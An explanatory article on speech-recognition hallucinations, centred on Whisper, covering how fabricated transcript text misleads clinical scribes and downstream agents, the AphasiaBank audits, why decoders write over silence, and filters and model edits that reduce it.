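# When perception components fabricate inputs that downstream agents act on

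## What a perception component is and what counts as a fabrication

A perception component is the part of a computer system that turns sound or images into text or data, which later parts of the system treat as observations. Examples are a speech recogniser, which turns a recording into a transcript, and an image reader, which turns a scan or photograph into a list of findings. The downstream agent is the program or person that decides or acts on this output, such as a doctor who prescribes from a note or a language model that changes a booking after a phone call. The agent typically has only the text to work from.

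Perception components make ordinary mistakes, such as writing one drug name for another. Some also produce output with no basis in the source signal, such as a sentence that nobody spoke or a finding that is absent from the image. This is fabrication, which most researchers call hallucination. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, think that word fits speech recognisers fairly well, because a recogniser converts a sensory signal and sometimes reports words that are not in it. For language models they prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false memories that fill gaps in recall. They stress that the likeness to human symptoms is functional, since neither kind of program perceives anything. The term "fabrication" covers both cases without implying experience.

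### One sentence on its way through a system

Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "I stopped taking the aspirin on Monday." A microphone converts the sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. A speech recogniser then searches for words that fit the numbers. Often several word sequences fit, as Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology for clinicians. The recogniser therefore also relies on statistical patterns from its training data. It produces a transcript, which further software may divide by speaker, labelling one voice as the patient and another as the doctor.

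The transcript goes to a language model, a program that builds text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. In a documentation product, the model writes a note, such as "Patient discontinued aspirin on Monday." In a product that can act on other systems, the model may issue a tool call, a structured command with named arguments, to mark aspirin as stopped in the medication database. A log keeps some record of the transcript and the action. Finally, a human reviewer may read the draft note and sign off on it, formally approving it as the official record, or may read the log weeks later to find out what the system did.

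Kuhn points out that after the device has turned the sound into numbers, each stage works from the output of the stage before it, with no access to the encounter itself. If the recogniser writes "started" for "stopped", the language model will write a tidy note saying that the patient has begun taking aspirin. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinical notes feed into prescriptions, billing, insurance and later treatment decisions, so the error spreads beyond the note.

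### The two stages of a medical scribe

A medical scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It usually consists of a speech recogniser, which transcribes the audio, and a language model, which writes the note from the transcript. Either can fabricate content. A recogniser does this when its transcript is "no longer adequately guided by the audio" (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*). A language model can do it even with a perfect transcript, because its output also reflects what clinical notes usually contain.

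An experiment at a Taiwanese hospital gives some idea of how much each stage contributes. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 327 recordings of nurses dictating notes in mixed Mandarin and English, and varied only the transcript given to the language model. With transcripts typed by people, 8.56% of the notes contained at least one unsupported claim. With transcripts from a recogniser tuned on nurses' speech, the figure was about the same, at 7.95%. Before tuning, the recogniser's error rate was 44.79%, compared with 6.67% afterwards, and its transcripts led to unsupported claims in 20% of the notes.

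The first figure covers only the writing stage, because the human transcripts served as the standard of truth. The increase to 20% shows the effect of a poor transcript, but not how much of that effect was fabrication, because the check flagged any claim that the human transcript did not support. A misheard drug name counted the same as an invented symptom. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the notes, and nurses made no formal count of their own.

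A writing stage can also pass on a false input faithfully. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, had medical students act out five consultations in Spanish and English, with a student interpreter who made 20 scripted errors. Two commercial scribes carried 11 and 12 of these errors into their notes. But when the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, one scribe's note still mentioned it, apparently from the original Spanish. The researchers had only the finished notes, so they could not tell which stage had dropped or kept a given fact, and neither can a doctor who reviews a note without its transcript.

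### Kinds of error

The table gives one made-up example of each error that matters in the cases below.

| Error | What happened | What the output contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Silence while the doctor types | "I also take warfarin." |
| Mistranscription | The patient says, "I take Celebrex." | "I take Celexa." |
| Omission | The patient says, "I'm allergic to penicillin." | Nothing about allergies |
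| Wrong attribution | The patient's husband says, "I have asthma." | "Patient has asthma." |
| Unsupported inference | The patient says by telephone, "My knee hurts." | "Knee tender on examination." |

Fabricated text, unlike a mistranscription, doesn't resemble the sound in the recording. For *HALAS*, a collection of recogniser errors on company earnings calls, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) told annotators to mark any text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. Two people judged each clip separately, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), so listeners can identify fabrications fairly reliably when they have the recording.

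A speech recogniser can mishear what a speaker said or fabricate something the speaker never said. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) gives an example of each. In one output, "millimeter" became "miller made her", which is wrong but sounds similar. In another, a line about how a Captain Lake looked became fluent dialogue between an Annabel and her Aunt Rachel. The same output can contain both kinds of error. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where a speaker's "pick the bread" became "Take the bread", followed by a cooking instruction that nobody gave.

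Omissions are more common than fabrications in clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. Omissions are also hard to spot, because a missing fact leaves no text for a reviewer to check. In one case from *One note in three* (2026), a study of three commercial scribes, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and left out the patient's allergy status.

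In wrong attribution, a component may record the words correctly but link them to the wrong person. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another draft included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy orders, which had started when a nurse came into the room. Jaiswal and colleagues expect more of these errors in India, where relatives often speak on a patient's behalf and many speech recognisers were trained mainly on conversations between two people.

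Unsupported inference starts from something real and adds to it. Two of the three scribes in *One note in three* wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. A scribe in the same study turned a patient's "yesterday" into an invented calendar date.

An error carried forward from an earlier component can be hard to distinguish from a fabrication. In one of the simulated consultations by Rabotin and colleagues, the patient said in Spanish that their hearing was poor, and the interpreter left this out. One scribe then wrote that the patient had ringing in the ear and "no other hearing problems". The researchers coded this as an interpreter error that the scribe had carried forward, but acknowledged that others might call it a hallucination. When they recoded borderline denials like this one, the share of errors carried forward fell from 55% to 45% for one scribe and from 60% to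 55% for the other.

Published rates depend heavily on such choices, so a rate of 1% in one paper and 20% in another may cover different kinds of error. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) counts a significant change of meaning as hallucination, which could include transcribing "is" as "isn't". The same mistake would be a phonetic error under the *HALAS* instructions. *Beyond human ears* notes that some studies of scribes also count omissions as hallucinations.

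### Word error rate and its blind spot

Developers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate. They line up its output with a correct transcript and count the words it substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). They then divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The formula gives every word the same weight. For example, a patient might say after an eye operation, "There is some extra bleeding from the left eye today," which is ten words.

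| Recogniser output | Error | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| There is some extra bleeding from **my** left eye today | 1 substitution | 1/10 = 10% |
| There **isn't** some extra bleeding from the left eye today | 1 substitution | 1/10 = 10% |

The first error is harmless, but the second reverses the report's meaning. Some scoring programs expand "isn't" to "is not", which makes the second error an insertion, but the score is still 10%.

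The reversal comes from *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), which tested the problem on 298 patient utterances from cataract follow-up calls and mock general-practice consultations. Two clinicians compared what the patient had said with what the recogniser produced, and judged whether the difference would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked their judgements poorly. Automatic measures that compare meaning did somewhat better, but none was reliable. The clinicians agreed on only 79% of the utterances before discussion, mostly because no impact is hard to distinguish from minimal impact.

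The score can also overstate how much meaning was lost. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), a study of people with a condition that affects articulation, a speaker read "She wore warm, fleecy, woolen overalls." The recogniser returned "Okay. She wore warm fleece overalls." One insertion, one substitution and one deletion over six words give a score of 50%, although most of the meaning is intact.

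Because word error rate is an average, a low rate can hide fabrications. If a recogniser transcribes a 1,000-word consultation perfectly but adds the five words "I am allergic to penicillin," its word error rate is 0.5%, which would look excellent to a buyer. In real recordings, Barański and colleagues found fabrications in utterances with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, and the rates for utterances with and without fabrications overlapped widely. Frieske and Shi likewise found that recognisers prone to hallucination could have about the same word error rate as others.

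The formula is undefined for non-speech audio (silence, music or noise) because the correct transcript is empty, so N is zero. *AURA* (2026) instead measures the share of such clips for which the recogniser produces any text. Counting fabrications in transcripts of ordinary speech is harder because someone has to compare the words with the audio.

### Correct reasoning from a false input

A fabricated input leads to a different kind of failure from a reasoning error. Suppose a transcript correctly records a penicillin allergy and an agent orders amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. Anyone who reads the log can see that the agent reasoned badly, because the order conflicts with the recorded allergy.

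Now suppose the patient has no allergy and never mentioned one, but the recogniser has added "I am allergic to penicillin" to the transcript. The agent avoids penicillins and orders another antibiotic. This is the right decision given its input, but the patient may receive a less suitable drug. A reviewer who checks the order against the transcript will find that they agree. To find the fault, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the chain, such as the patient's account or the source audio recording.

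Better reasoning downstream helps only when the invented line conflicts with something else the agent knows. The wording alone is little help in spotting a fabrication. Barański and colleagues tested whether a language model's measure of how improbable a text is could identify the fabrications in their collection. It scored no higher than 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They used GPT-2, which is small and old, and a current model with access to the patient's history might do better. But many of the fabrications were very short and ordinary, such as "okay", "thank you" and "yes". If an agent asks a caller whether to cancel an order and the recogniser transcribes the pause that follows as "yes", the agent will cancel the order, and the log will look as if the caller consented.

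## Sentences Whisper added to recorded interviews

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. Koenecke and colleagues ran the first large outside test of how often it fabricates speech. They published in 2024, but their main results come from transcripts made in April and May 2023. They found fabricated text in 1.4% of short recordings.

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or another brain injury. The participants talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. AphasiaBank licenses its recordings for research only, so OpenAI is unlikely to have trained Whisper on them. The archive also includes human transcripts, so the researchers could compare Whisper's output with them.

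The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 speakers into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, averaging ten seconds. They sent every segment to OpenAI's online service twice, using the default settings except that they set the language to English.

### Running the same audio twice

Checking 26,280 transcripts by ear would have been very slow, so the researchers looked for a faster method. They had noticed that when Whisper transcribes the same audio twice, the real speech comes out much the same but the invented text often changes. In the "pick the bread" recording, for example, one run added an instruction about softened butter and the other one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

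A program therefore picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens (words or parts of words) and Whisper had written more than the speaker said. The researchers reviewed these segments by hand and confirmed fabrications in 187 of them.

This method undercounts invented text. If both runs produced the same invented sentence, the transcripts matched and the program did not flag the sentence. It would also usually have missed a single invented word, or invented text that replaced real speech without making the transcript longer. The researchers also left out text in other languages because they lacked the resources to check whether the speaker had switched languages.

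Stock phrases could account for much of what the program missed. Barański and colleagues collected fabrications on earnings calls, and the ten most common phrases made up 53% to 66% of those from OpenAI's three versions of Whisper. A recogniser that adds "thank you" to many different recordings may well add it both times it transcribes the same one.

According to *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026), Whisper first searches for the most probable wording. If the result scores badly on its internal confidence measures, it tries again and chooses words partly at random, with more randomness at each attempt. This probably explains why some fabrications changed between Koenecke and colleagues' runs even though they had left the randomness setting at zero.

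It would also mean that when a fabrication has good confidence scores, a second run tends to produce the same one. Such fabrications seem to be common. Jasiński and colleagues built a detector that used only Whisper's confidence measures, and its F1 score was 23.6%, where 100% means finding every fabrication with no false alarms.

In a live product, a developer could run audio through Whisper twice and flag passages where the transcripts disagree. But without a human transcript, the developer could not apply the researchers' test for extra text, and the flags would include many ordinary mistranscriptions. Two matching transcripts would not be good evidence that somebody said the words, either.

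### What the invented text contained

Of the 187 segments, 125 had invented text in both runs and 62 in only one, for a total of 312 transcripts with fabrications. The invented text typically followed an accurate transcript of the real speech, which makes it easy to trust.

One speaker told a story about a girl who called her father to fetch a cat from a tree. Whisper transcribed this correctly but then added "The others sat next to her and fondled her" in one transcript and "That's my daughter" in another. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, gives an example with more obvious medical consequences. A speaker mentioned falling ill with a virus, and Whisper added, "but I didn't take any medication, I took Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

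Koenecke and colleagues sorted the fabrications by theme and identified three kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Share of the 312 transcripts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetuating violence | 19% | Violence or death, sexual content, stereotypes about groups |
| Inaccurate associations | 13% | Invented names, places, relationships or health conditions |
| False authority | 8% | Phrases typical of video presenters, thanks to viewers, links to websites |

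Some transcripts fell into more than one category, and 38% fell into at least one. That 38% makes up about 0.45% of all the transcripts in the study.

These figures refer to potential harm from relying on the text, since the researchers did not study any real decisions based on the transcripts. They had in mind uses such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls, where an invented violent remark could count against the speaker, and screening video job interviews. They also argue that a fabrication can mislead a reader more than a mistranscription. Someone who reads "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "violins", but an invented sentence contains no such clue.

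The three categories are a poor guide to what would mislead a downstream agent. "Thank you for watching" counts as harmful, although most readers of an interview transcript would recognise the mistake. An invented "yes" that leads an agent to cancel a caller's order fits none of the three categories.

### Differences between speakers

Whisper fabricated text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The difference was statistically significant, including in a comparison of speakers of similar age, sex, race and education. But the two groups' segments differed in length, so the comparison depends on whether fabrications are counted per segment or per unit of length. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the study's counts and averages.

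| | Speakers with aphasia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 5,335 | 7,805 |
| Average length | 15.5 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| Average words spoken | 12 | 16 |
| Segments with fabrications | 92 (1.7%) | 95 (1.2%) |
| Such segments per hour of audio | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Such segments per 1,000 words spoken | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The control group had more fabrications per hour of audio, but speakers with aphasia had nearly twice as many per word spoken. The per-word rate probably matters more to the speakers, because someone with aphasia needs more time to say the same thing and runs a higher risk that Whisper will add something false to it.

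The researchers suspected that pauses caused the fabrications, so they measured pauses with voice activity detection, a separate program that marks which stretches of audio contain speech. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that accounted for speakers and recordings, segments with longer pauses or more words were more likely to contain fabrications.

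Pauses explain only part of the difference. Among speakers with aphasia, silence made up an average of 42.4% of segments with fabrications and 40.6% of segments without, a gap too small to predict which recordings will contain fabrications. When the researchers matched segments for speaking speed, share of silence and speakers' backgrounds, Whisper still produced significantly more fabrications in those from people with aphasia.

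A February 2024 experiment by Mei and colleagues also complicates the explanation. They altered 241 recordings in several ways and transcribed them again. Adding ten seconds of silence at the start did not significantly increase fabrications, but some kinds of continuous noise did, and so did cutting the recording off mid-sentence. Whisper often added a word or two after the cut, as if finishing the sentence. The experiment did not test long pauses in the middle of speech, which are typical of aphasia.

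The same team's larger audit found a much wider gap between the groups. It used 6,185 AphasiaBank recordings, transcribed in October 2023. The researchers used automatic text measures to pick the 1,198 transcripts that differed most from the human versions and checked those by hand, rather than running the audio twice. They found fabrications in 56 transcripts, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia.

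Some of that gap may come from how recordings were selected for the hand check. Control recordings in this audit averaged 100 words, compared with 27 for those of speakers with aphasia, so an invented sentence changed a control recording's scores less and the hand check was more likely to miss it. Because the check could miss invented sentences, the overall rate of 0.9% is a minimum.

That rate includes a kind of error that the earlier 1.4% did not. In 35 of the 56 transcripts, Whisper had written text in a language other than English, which the earlier study left out. Without those transcripts, the rate is about 0.3%.

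### The December 2023 rerun and rival services

On 11 December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 failed segments through Whisper again. Only 12 still produced fabrications, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Chance cannot explain the drop, because in the spring a segment that failed in one of the two runs also failed in the other about 80% of the time. The researchers think the likely cause was an update to Whisper in late November.

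Most of the known failures did not recur in the rerun, but the rerun does not give a new overall rate. To estimate that rate, the researchers also transcribed a random sample of 250 segments, mostly from speakers with aphasia, and found one fabrication that had not appeared in the spring. With a sample of this size, the true rate of new fabrications could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%, so the result can't establish that Whisper had become safer on recordings in general.

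The researchers also ran the 187 segments through two Google recognisers and services from Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. They found no comparable fabrications and concluded that the problem was, at the time, "an OpenAI-specific concern".

The comparison was uneven because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed. A rival that fabricated on a different 1.4% of recordings would probably have passed. Even if its failures were unrelated to Whisper's, it would have failed on only two or three of the 187 segments, and by luck might have failed on none. Luck is a less likely explanation for clean results from all six recognisers, so the rivals probably did fabricate less on this kind of speech, but the test could not show that they never fabricated. A later audit by Mei and colleagues also found fabrications only in Whisper's output, although it checked the other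 five services less thoroughly.

Barański and colleagues later found that speech recognisers from the chip maker Nvidia also fabricate text. They tested three of them alongside four versions of OpenAI's Whisper, one of which other developers had modified. The Nvidia models fabricated text on 30% to 34% of the recordings, and the Whisper versions on 21% to 44%. These rates are far above what an ordinary user would see, because the researchers had picked recordings on which the recognisers disagreed. They did not test the commercial services from the earlier comparison.

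### From a segment to a conversation

A rate of about 1% sounds low, but it applies to ten seconds of audio. To estimate the risk for a whole conversation, the rate per transcript is more useful than the rate per segment, because a product normally transcribes each recording once. In the spring of 2023, that rate was:

312 / 26,280 ≈ 1.2%

The chance that a given segment comes out without a fabrication is then about 98.8%. For a conversation of 60 segments, or about ten minutes, the chance that all of them do is 98.8% multiplied by itself 60 times, which is about 49%. So about half of such conversations would contain at least one fabrication:

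1 − (1 − 0.012)^60 ≈ 0.5

This calculation assumes that each segment fails independently of the others, and the study's data suggest otherwise. If failures were random in each run, only about two of the 13,140 segments would have failed both times, but 125 did. Fabrication therefore depends heavily on the recording. Segments from one conversation share a speaker, a microphone and a room, so fabrications are likely to cluster in some conversations. In an extreme case, a tenth of conversations could contain all the fabrications, typically several each, while the average rate per segment stayed the same.

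The true figure could also be higher. The detection method missed some fabrications, and the researchers transcribed sentences one at a time, whereas many products transcribe a continuous recording, including the gaps.

In a small study, *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024) used a later version of Whisper, large-v3, to transcribe 16 mock clinical interviews of about two minutes each. Four of the transcripts contained a sentence that nobody had said. In one, a woman talked about her mother's death, and Whisper added the German for "My wife, whom I loved so much."

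The calculation above predicts fabrications in about 13% of two-minute conversations. Dolev and colleagues found them in 4 of 16 interviews (25%), but with so few interviews, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%. The task was also different, since Whisper was turning Swiss German speech into Standard German text. Still, the result suggests that fabrications can occur in a fair share of conversations even when the output is otherwise good. Twenty-eight readers compared sentences from three of the interviews with human translations and rated Whisper 4.36 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning.

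The choice of unit may also explain some of the much higher rates other users have reported. In an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024), one user had found fabrications in eight out of ten transcripts, and another had found them in about half of 100 hours of material. These were informal counts without a shared definition. But at 1.2% per segment, again assuming independence, a recording of about 22 minutes would have an 80% chance of containing a fabrication. A count of eight in ten is therefore compatible with the AphasiaBank result if the transcripts were long.

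According to the same report, OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where errors could seriously affect outcomes, but hospitals were already using tools built on it.

The estimate of one conversation in two applies to the service that OpenAI ran in the spring of 2023, on interviews in which many of the speakers had a language disorder. The December rerun showed that such a figure can become outdated within months, because a change by OpenAI had removed most of the known failures. A customer who had tested the service in May would have had to test it again to find this out. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that newer versions still fabricated text in tests on clips without speech.

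## Why a speech recogniser writes when nobody is speaking, and what stops it

A speech recogniser should write nothing for a recording of a quiet, empty room. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, a September 2026 study by Husein Zolkepli of the Malaysian company Scicom, found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of room tone (61.9%). The model also wrote words for 97.0% of 600 music clips, a few of which may have contained singing, and for 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds without a voice. The cause is how the program picks its words. Several remedies work well, but most also make the recogniser more likely to drop real speech.

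### How the decoder picks each word

Whisper has an encoder, which converts up to 30 seconds of audio into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the transcript one token at a time. At each step, the decoder gives every possible next token a probability:

p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x)

Here y_t is the next token, y_1 to y_{t−1} are the tokens already written, and x is the encoded audio. In greedy decoding, the simplest setting, the program adds the most probable token to the text and repeats the calculation until the most probable token is a special marker that ends the transcript.

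Hundreds of words could follow "I stopped taking the", but the recogniser writes "aspirin" because that word matches the sounds. If the audio contains only the hum of an air conditioner, the sounds don't make any particular word more likely, so the recogniser's choice depends mainly on patterns in its training text. The decoder can return an empty transcript only if the end marker scores higher than every word at the first step.

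Suppose, using made-up numbers, that "Thank" gets a probability of 30% for a clip of humming, just ahead of the end marker. Because "Thank you for watching" is so common in subtitles, "you", "for", "watching" and the end marker might then each get 90% in turn, so that a weak first guess leads to a fluent sentence.

Some recognisers of an older design, called CTC, are less prone to writing text when nobody is speaking. They label each short slice of audio and can label a slice as blank. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) compared one with Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of city noises such as drilling and sirens. The CTC model produced text for 13.52% of the clips and Whisper for 99.97%.

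### Stock phrases and loops

OpenAI trained the first Whisper to predict the transcripts of 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, and nobody had checked all of those transcripts (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) attributes Whisper's tolerance of accents and background noise to the size and variety of this data. But the data probably also included many stretches of music or silence paired with text, such as a subtitler's credit at the end of a video. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) argues that such pairs lead the model to associate non-speech audio with fluent text.

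OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data, as Gaido, Papi and colleagues (2024) note in *MOSEL*, so the evidence for this explanation comes mostly from Whisper's output. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, which preceded their work on *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noise, natural sounds and silence. It wrote words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" 10.3%.

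People say "thank you" in all sorts of recordings, so that phrase is weak evidence. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community", also in the top 15, is much stronger evidence because it is a written credit that hardly anyone reads aloud. Zolkepli lists similar phrases in other languages, including the Russian for "to be continued".

The sound has little influence on which phrase appears. When Barański and colleagues shortened or lengthened clips, Whisper repeated the phrase it had invented for the original clip in at most 31% of the cases where it fabricated anything.

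The formula also helps explain loops, in which a recogniser writes the same words over and over. Each repetition is added to the earlier text and makes another more probable. In normal speech, the decoder's attention moves forward through the recording as it writes, so new sounds break the pattern. According to *AURA*, when the decoder stops following the audio, its attention may stick to one moment, spread across many or jump about.

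Loops appeared in 9.1% of the fabrications on pure noise, but they are a bigger problem when noise comes before or after speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added non-speech sounds at the start, the end or both. They detected fabrications in 0.3% of the results with one-second additions and in 44.5% with 30-second additions, which make a recording too long for Whisper to process in one piece. About 80% of the detected cases involved loops, although the detector looked only for loops and known phrases and would have missed other inventions. A doctor who stops talking to type or examine a patient can easily leave a gap of 30 seconds.

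### Why published rates differ

Four teams ran the same model, large-v3, on UrbanSound8K, and their results show how much a published rate depends on the method. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports the lowest rate, but it first discarded every clip that Whisper rated as probably free of speech.

| Study | What counted as a fabrication | Rate |
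|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output | 99.97% |
| *AURA* | Any output except blank space | 98.00% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Any clip that passed Whisper's default filter | 95.98% |
| *AURA* | Any text left after a standard clean-up | 89.18% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Any output, if Whisper's no-speech probability was 0.6 or lower | 76.08% |

The two figures from *AURA* describe the same transcripts, but a lone full stop counts only towards the first because the clean-up for the second removes punctuation. Whether punctuation counts makes an even bigger difference on room tone. In Zolkepli's test, large-v3 produced some output for every clip and produced words for 61.9% of them.

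On non-speech sounds, Barański and colleagues found a rate of 40.3% and Zolkepli found 89.9%. Both ignored output that was only punctuation, so counting rules don't explain the gap. Decoding settings probably explain much of it. Barański and colleagues left most settings in OpenAI's program at their defaults, which include a filter for non-speech audio. In Zolkepli's tests, every OpenAI model wrote at least a full stop for every clip, so no filter can have been discarding output.

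The fabrication rate also depends on the choice of clips. Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 sounds to fixed lengths and found fabrications in 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of 30-second clips. Most of their main collection came from AudioSet, which uses ten-second clips from YouTube, whereas UrbanSound8K clips last four seconds at most. But length can't be the only factor, because about 41% of ordinary AudioSet clips produced fabrications in another of their tests.

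These rates apply only to audio without speech, and many test collections contain almost no such audio. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for long loops and for words where a voice detector found no voice. Large-v3 failed in one of these ways on 54.7% of the AudioSet clips but only 0.41% of the GigaSpeech clips. Like AudioSet, GigaSpeech includes YouTube audio, along with podcasts, but its makers cut the recordings to the parts with speech. A hospital that tests a recogniser on collections like GigaSpeech will rarely see the problem.

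### Filters around the recogniser

The most direct remedy is to use voice activity detection to cut stretches without speech before the audio reaches the recogniser. Barański and colleagues compared it with other filters on recordings of speech with added noise. Without a filter, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8%, meaning it made more errors than there were words in the correct transcripts. A detector called Silero reduced the rate to 8.0%, but an older one, WebRTC, reduced it only to 68.3%.

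A detector can also mistake noise for speech. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 61% for a version of the Silero detector on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. At that accuracy, many of the clips would still have reached the recogniser.

Whisper has a filter of its own, but it discards a passage only if two conditions hold. The probability of a special no-speech token must be above 0.6, and the average log-probability of the written tokens must be below −1. The made-up "Thank you for watching" above would survive:

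(ln 0.3 + 4 × ln 0.9) / 5 ≈ −0.33

The four easy tokens outweigh the weak first guess, so the sentence counts as confident and would stay in the transcript even if the no-speech probability were 0.99. Aparin and colleagues report that the no-speech probability is also often too low. This fits Jasiński and colleagues' finding that Whisper's confidence measures detect fabrications poorly.

A stricter rule that uses only the no-speech probability helps some versions of Whisper more than others. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala lowered the threshold for the medium-sized model from 0.6 to 0.4. Its average fabrication rate on three collections of noise fell from 29.5% to 13.1%, and the model rejected only 0.8% of real speech. For large-v3, lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduced the rate only from 47.2% to 46.0%.

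Some products don't have these thresholds. Many companies run Whisper through general-purpose software for serving AI models, and Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular choice, offers neither threshold. The same model may therefore give customers very different results depending on how the vendor runs it.

Developers can also search the finished transcript for phrases that the recogniser is known to fabricate, and delete them. Barański and colleagues built a list of these phrases, and together with a program that removes looped text, it cut the word error rate in their noise test from 104.8% to 17.1%. They had to leave out "thank you", "so" and "okay", because people often say them. The list therefore misses the most common fabrication, and it can't catch an invented "yes".

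When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tried the same approach, the rate on UrbanSound8K fell only from 76.08% to 75.41%. They built their own list from only 1,200 clips, so a longer one might have done better. Zolkepli compiled 40,891 phrases in 100 languages and found that 53.6% of large-v3's output on clips without a voice matched one exactly, but so did roughly a fifth of the output on clips with speech. Deleting every match would therefore remove some things that people really said, unless another program had already established that the clip contained no speech.

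### Changing the model's internals

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the decoder's attention heads, small units that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next. They switched off each of large-v3's 20 heads in turn, across all decoder layers, and identified the three that contributed most to fabrication. Switching off all three reduced the share of UrbanSound8K clips that produced text from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on clear audiobook recordings from 2.12% to 3.57%.

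They got a better result by leaving the heads on and retraining only those three, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. This version, Calm-Whisper, produced text for 15.51% of the noise clips and had a word error rate of 2.19% on speech. When they retrained the whole decoder on the same kind of data, it produced text for 0.01% of the noise clips, but its word error rate was 100%, the same as if it had written nothing.

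*AURA* shows the same trade-off in smaller steps. Its method learns slight adjustments to the heads that connect the text to the audio, and can apply them more strongly when the attention pattern looks unstable. After five rounds of training on non-speech audio, 4.39% of UrbanSound8K clips still produced text, and the word error rate on clear speech had risen from 1.91% to 2.05%. After 25 rounds, only 0.93% of clips produced text, but the word error rate was 4.40%.

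Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala leave the trained model as it is and edit its internal state while it runs. They recorded the decoder's state, a long list of numbers h, for noise clips that produced text and for noise clips that Whisper correctly rejected. From the differences they calculated a few directions, B, that separate the two groups best. While Whisper runs, the method subtracts the part of h that lies along those directions, with α setting the strength:

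h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

The edit raises Whisper's no-speech probability on noise, so the model's threshold rejects more clips. Because the edit has some of the same effect on speech, the researchers also tested a gated version, which edits the state only if Whisper has already given the clip a no-speech probability of at least 0.05.

The next table applies their results for large-v3 to an imaginary recording with 200 stretches of noise and 800 stretches of clear speech. The noise figures use the average rate across three collections, and the speech figures come from audiobook readings.

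| Method | Noise stretches with invented text | Speech stretches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's no-speech threshold alone | 94 | 0 |
| Voice activity detection | 10 | 0 |
| Gated edit | 8 | 23 |
| Edit applied to everything | 2 | 84 |

The 94 may be wrong, because the paper gives an identical rate for two different models on one of the collections. Still, voice activity detection looks like the best choice here, since it removes nearly as many fabrications as the gated edit and loses no speech. But the test used audiobook readers, who speak clearly into a good microphone, so it doesn't show how often a detector would cut out a patient who mumbles an answer from across the room.

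Reducing fabrication can also damage recognition in a language that the developers didn't tune for. Aparin and colleagues edited the encoder using an additional network that breaks its activity down into thousands of separate features. Adjusting ten of these features at each of two layers lowered large-v3's fabrication rate on noise from 86.88% to 27.33%. The word error rate on clear English speech rose from 2.11% to 3.70%, but on one set of Chinese recordings the character error rate rose from 9.29% to 59.92%. The additional network probably caused part of this increase, since it had apparently not been trained on Chinese speech and made recognition worse even without the adjustments.

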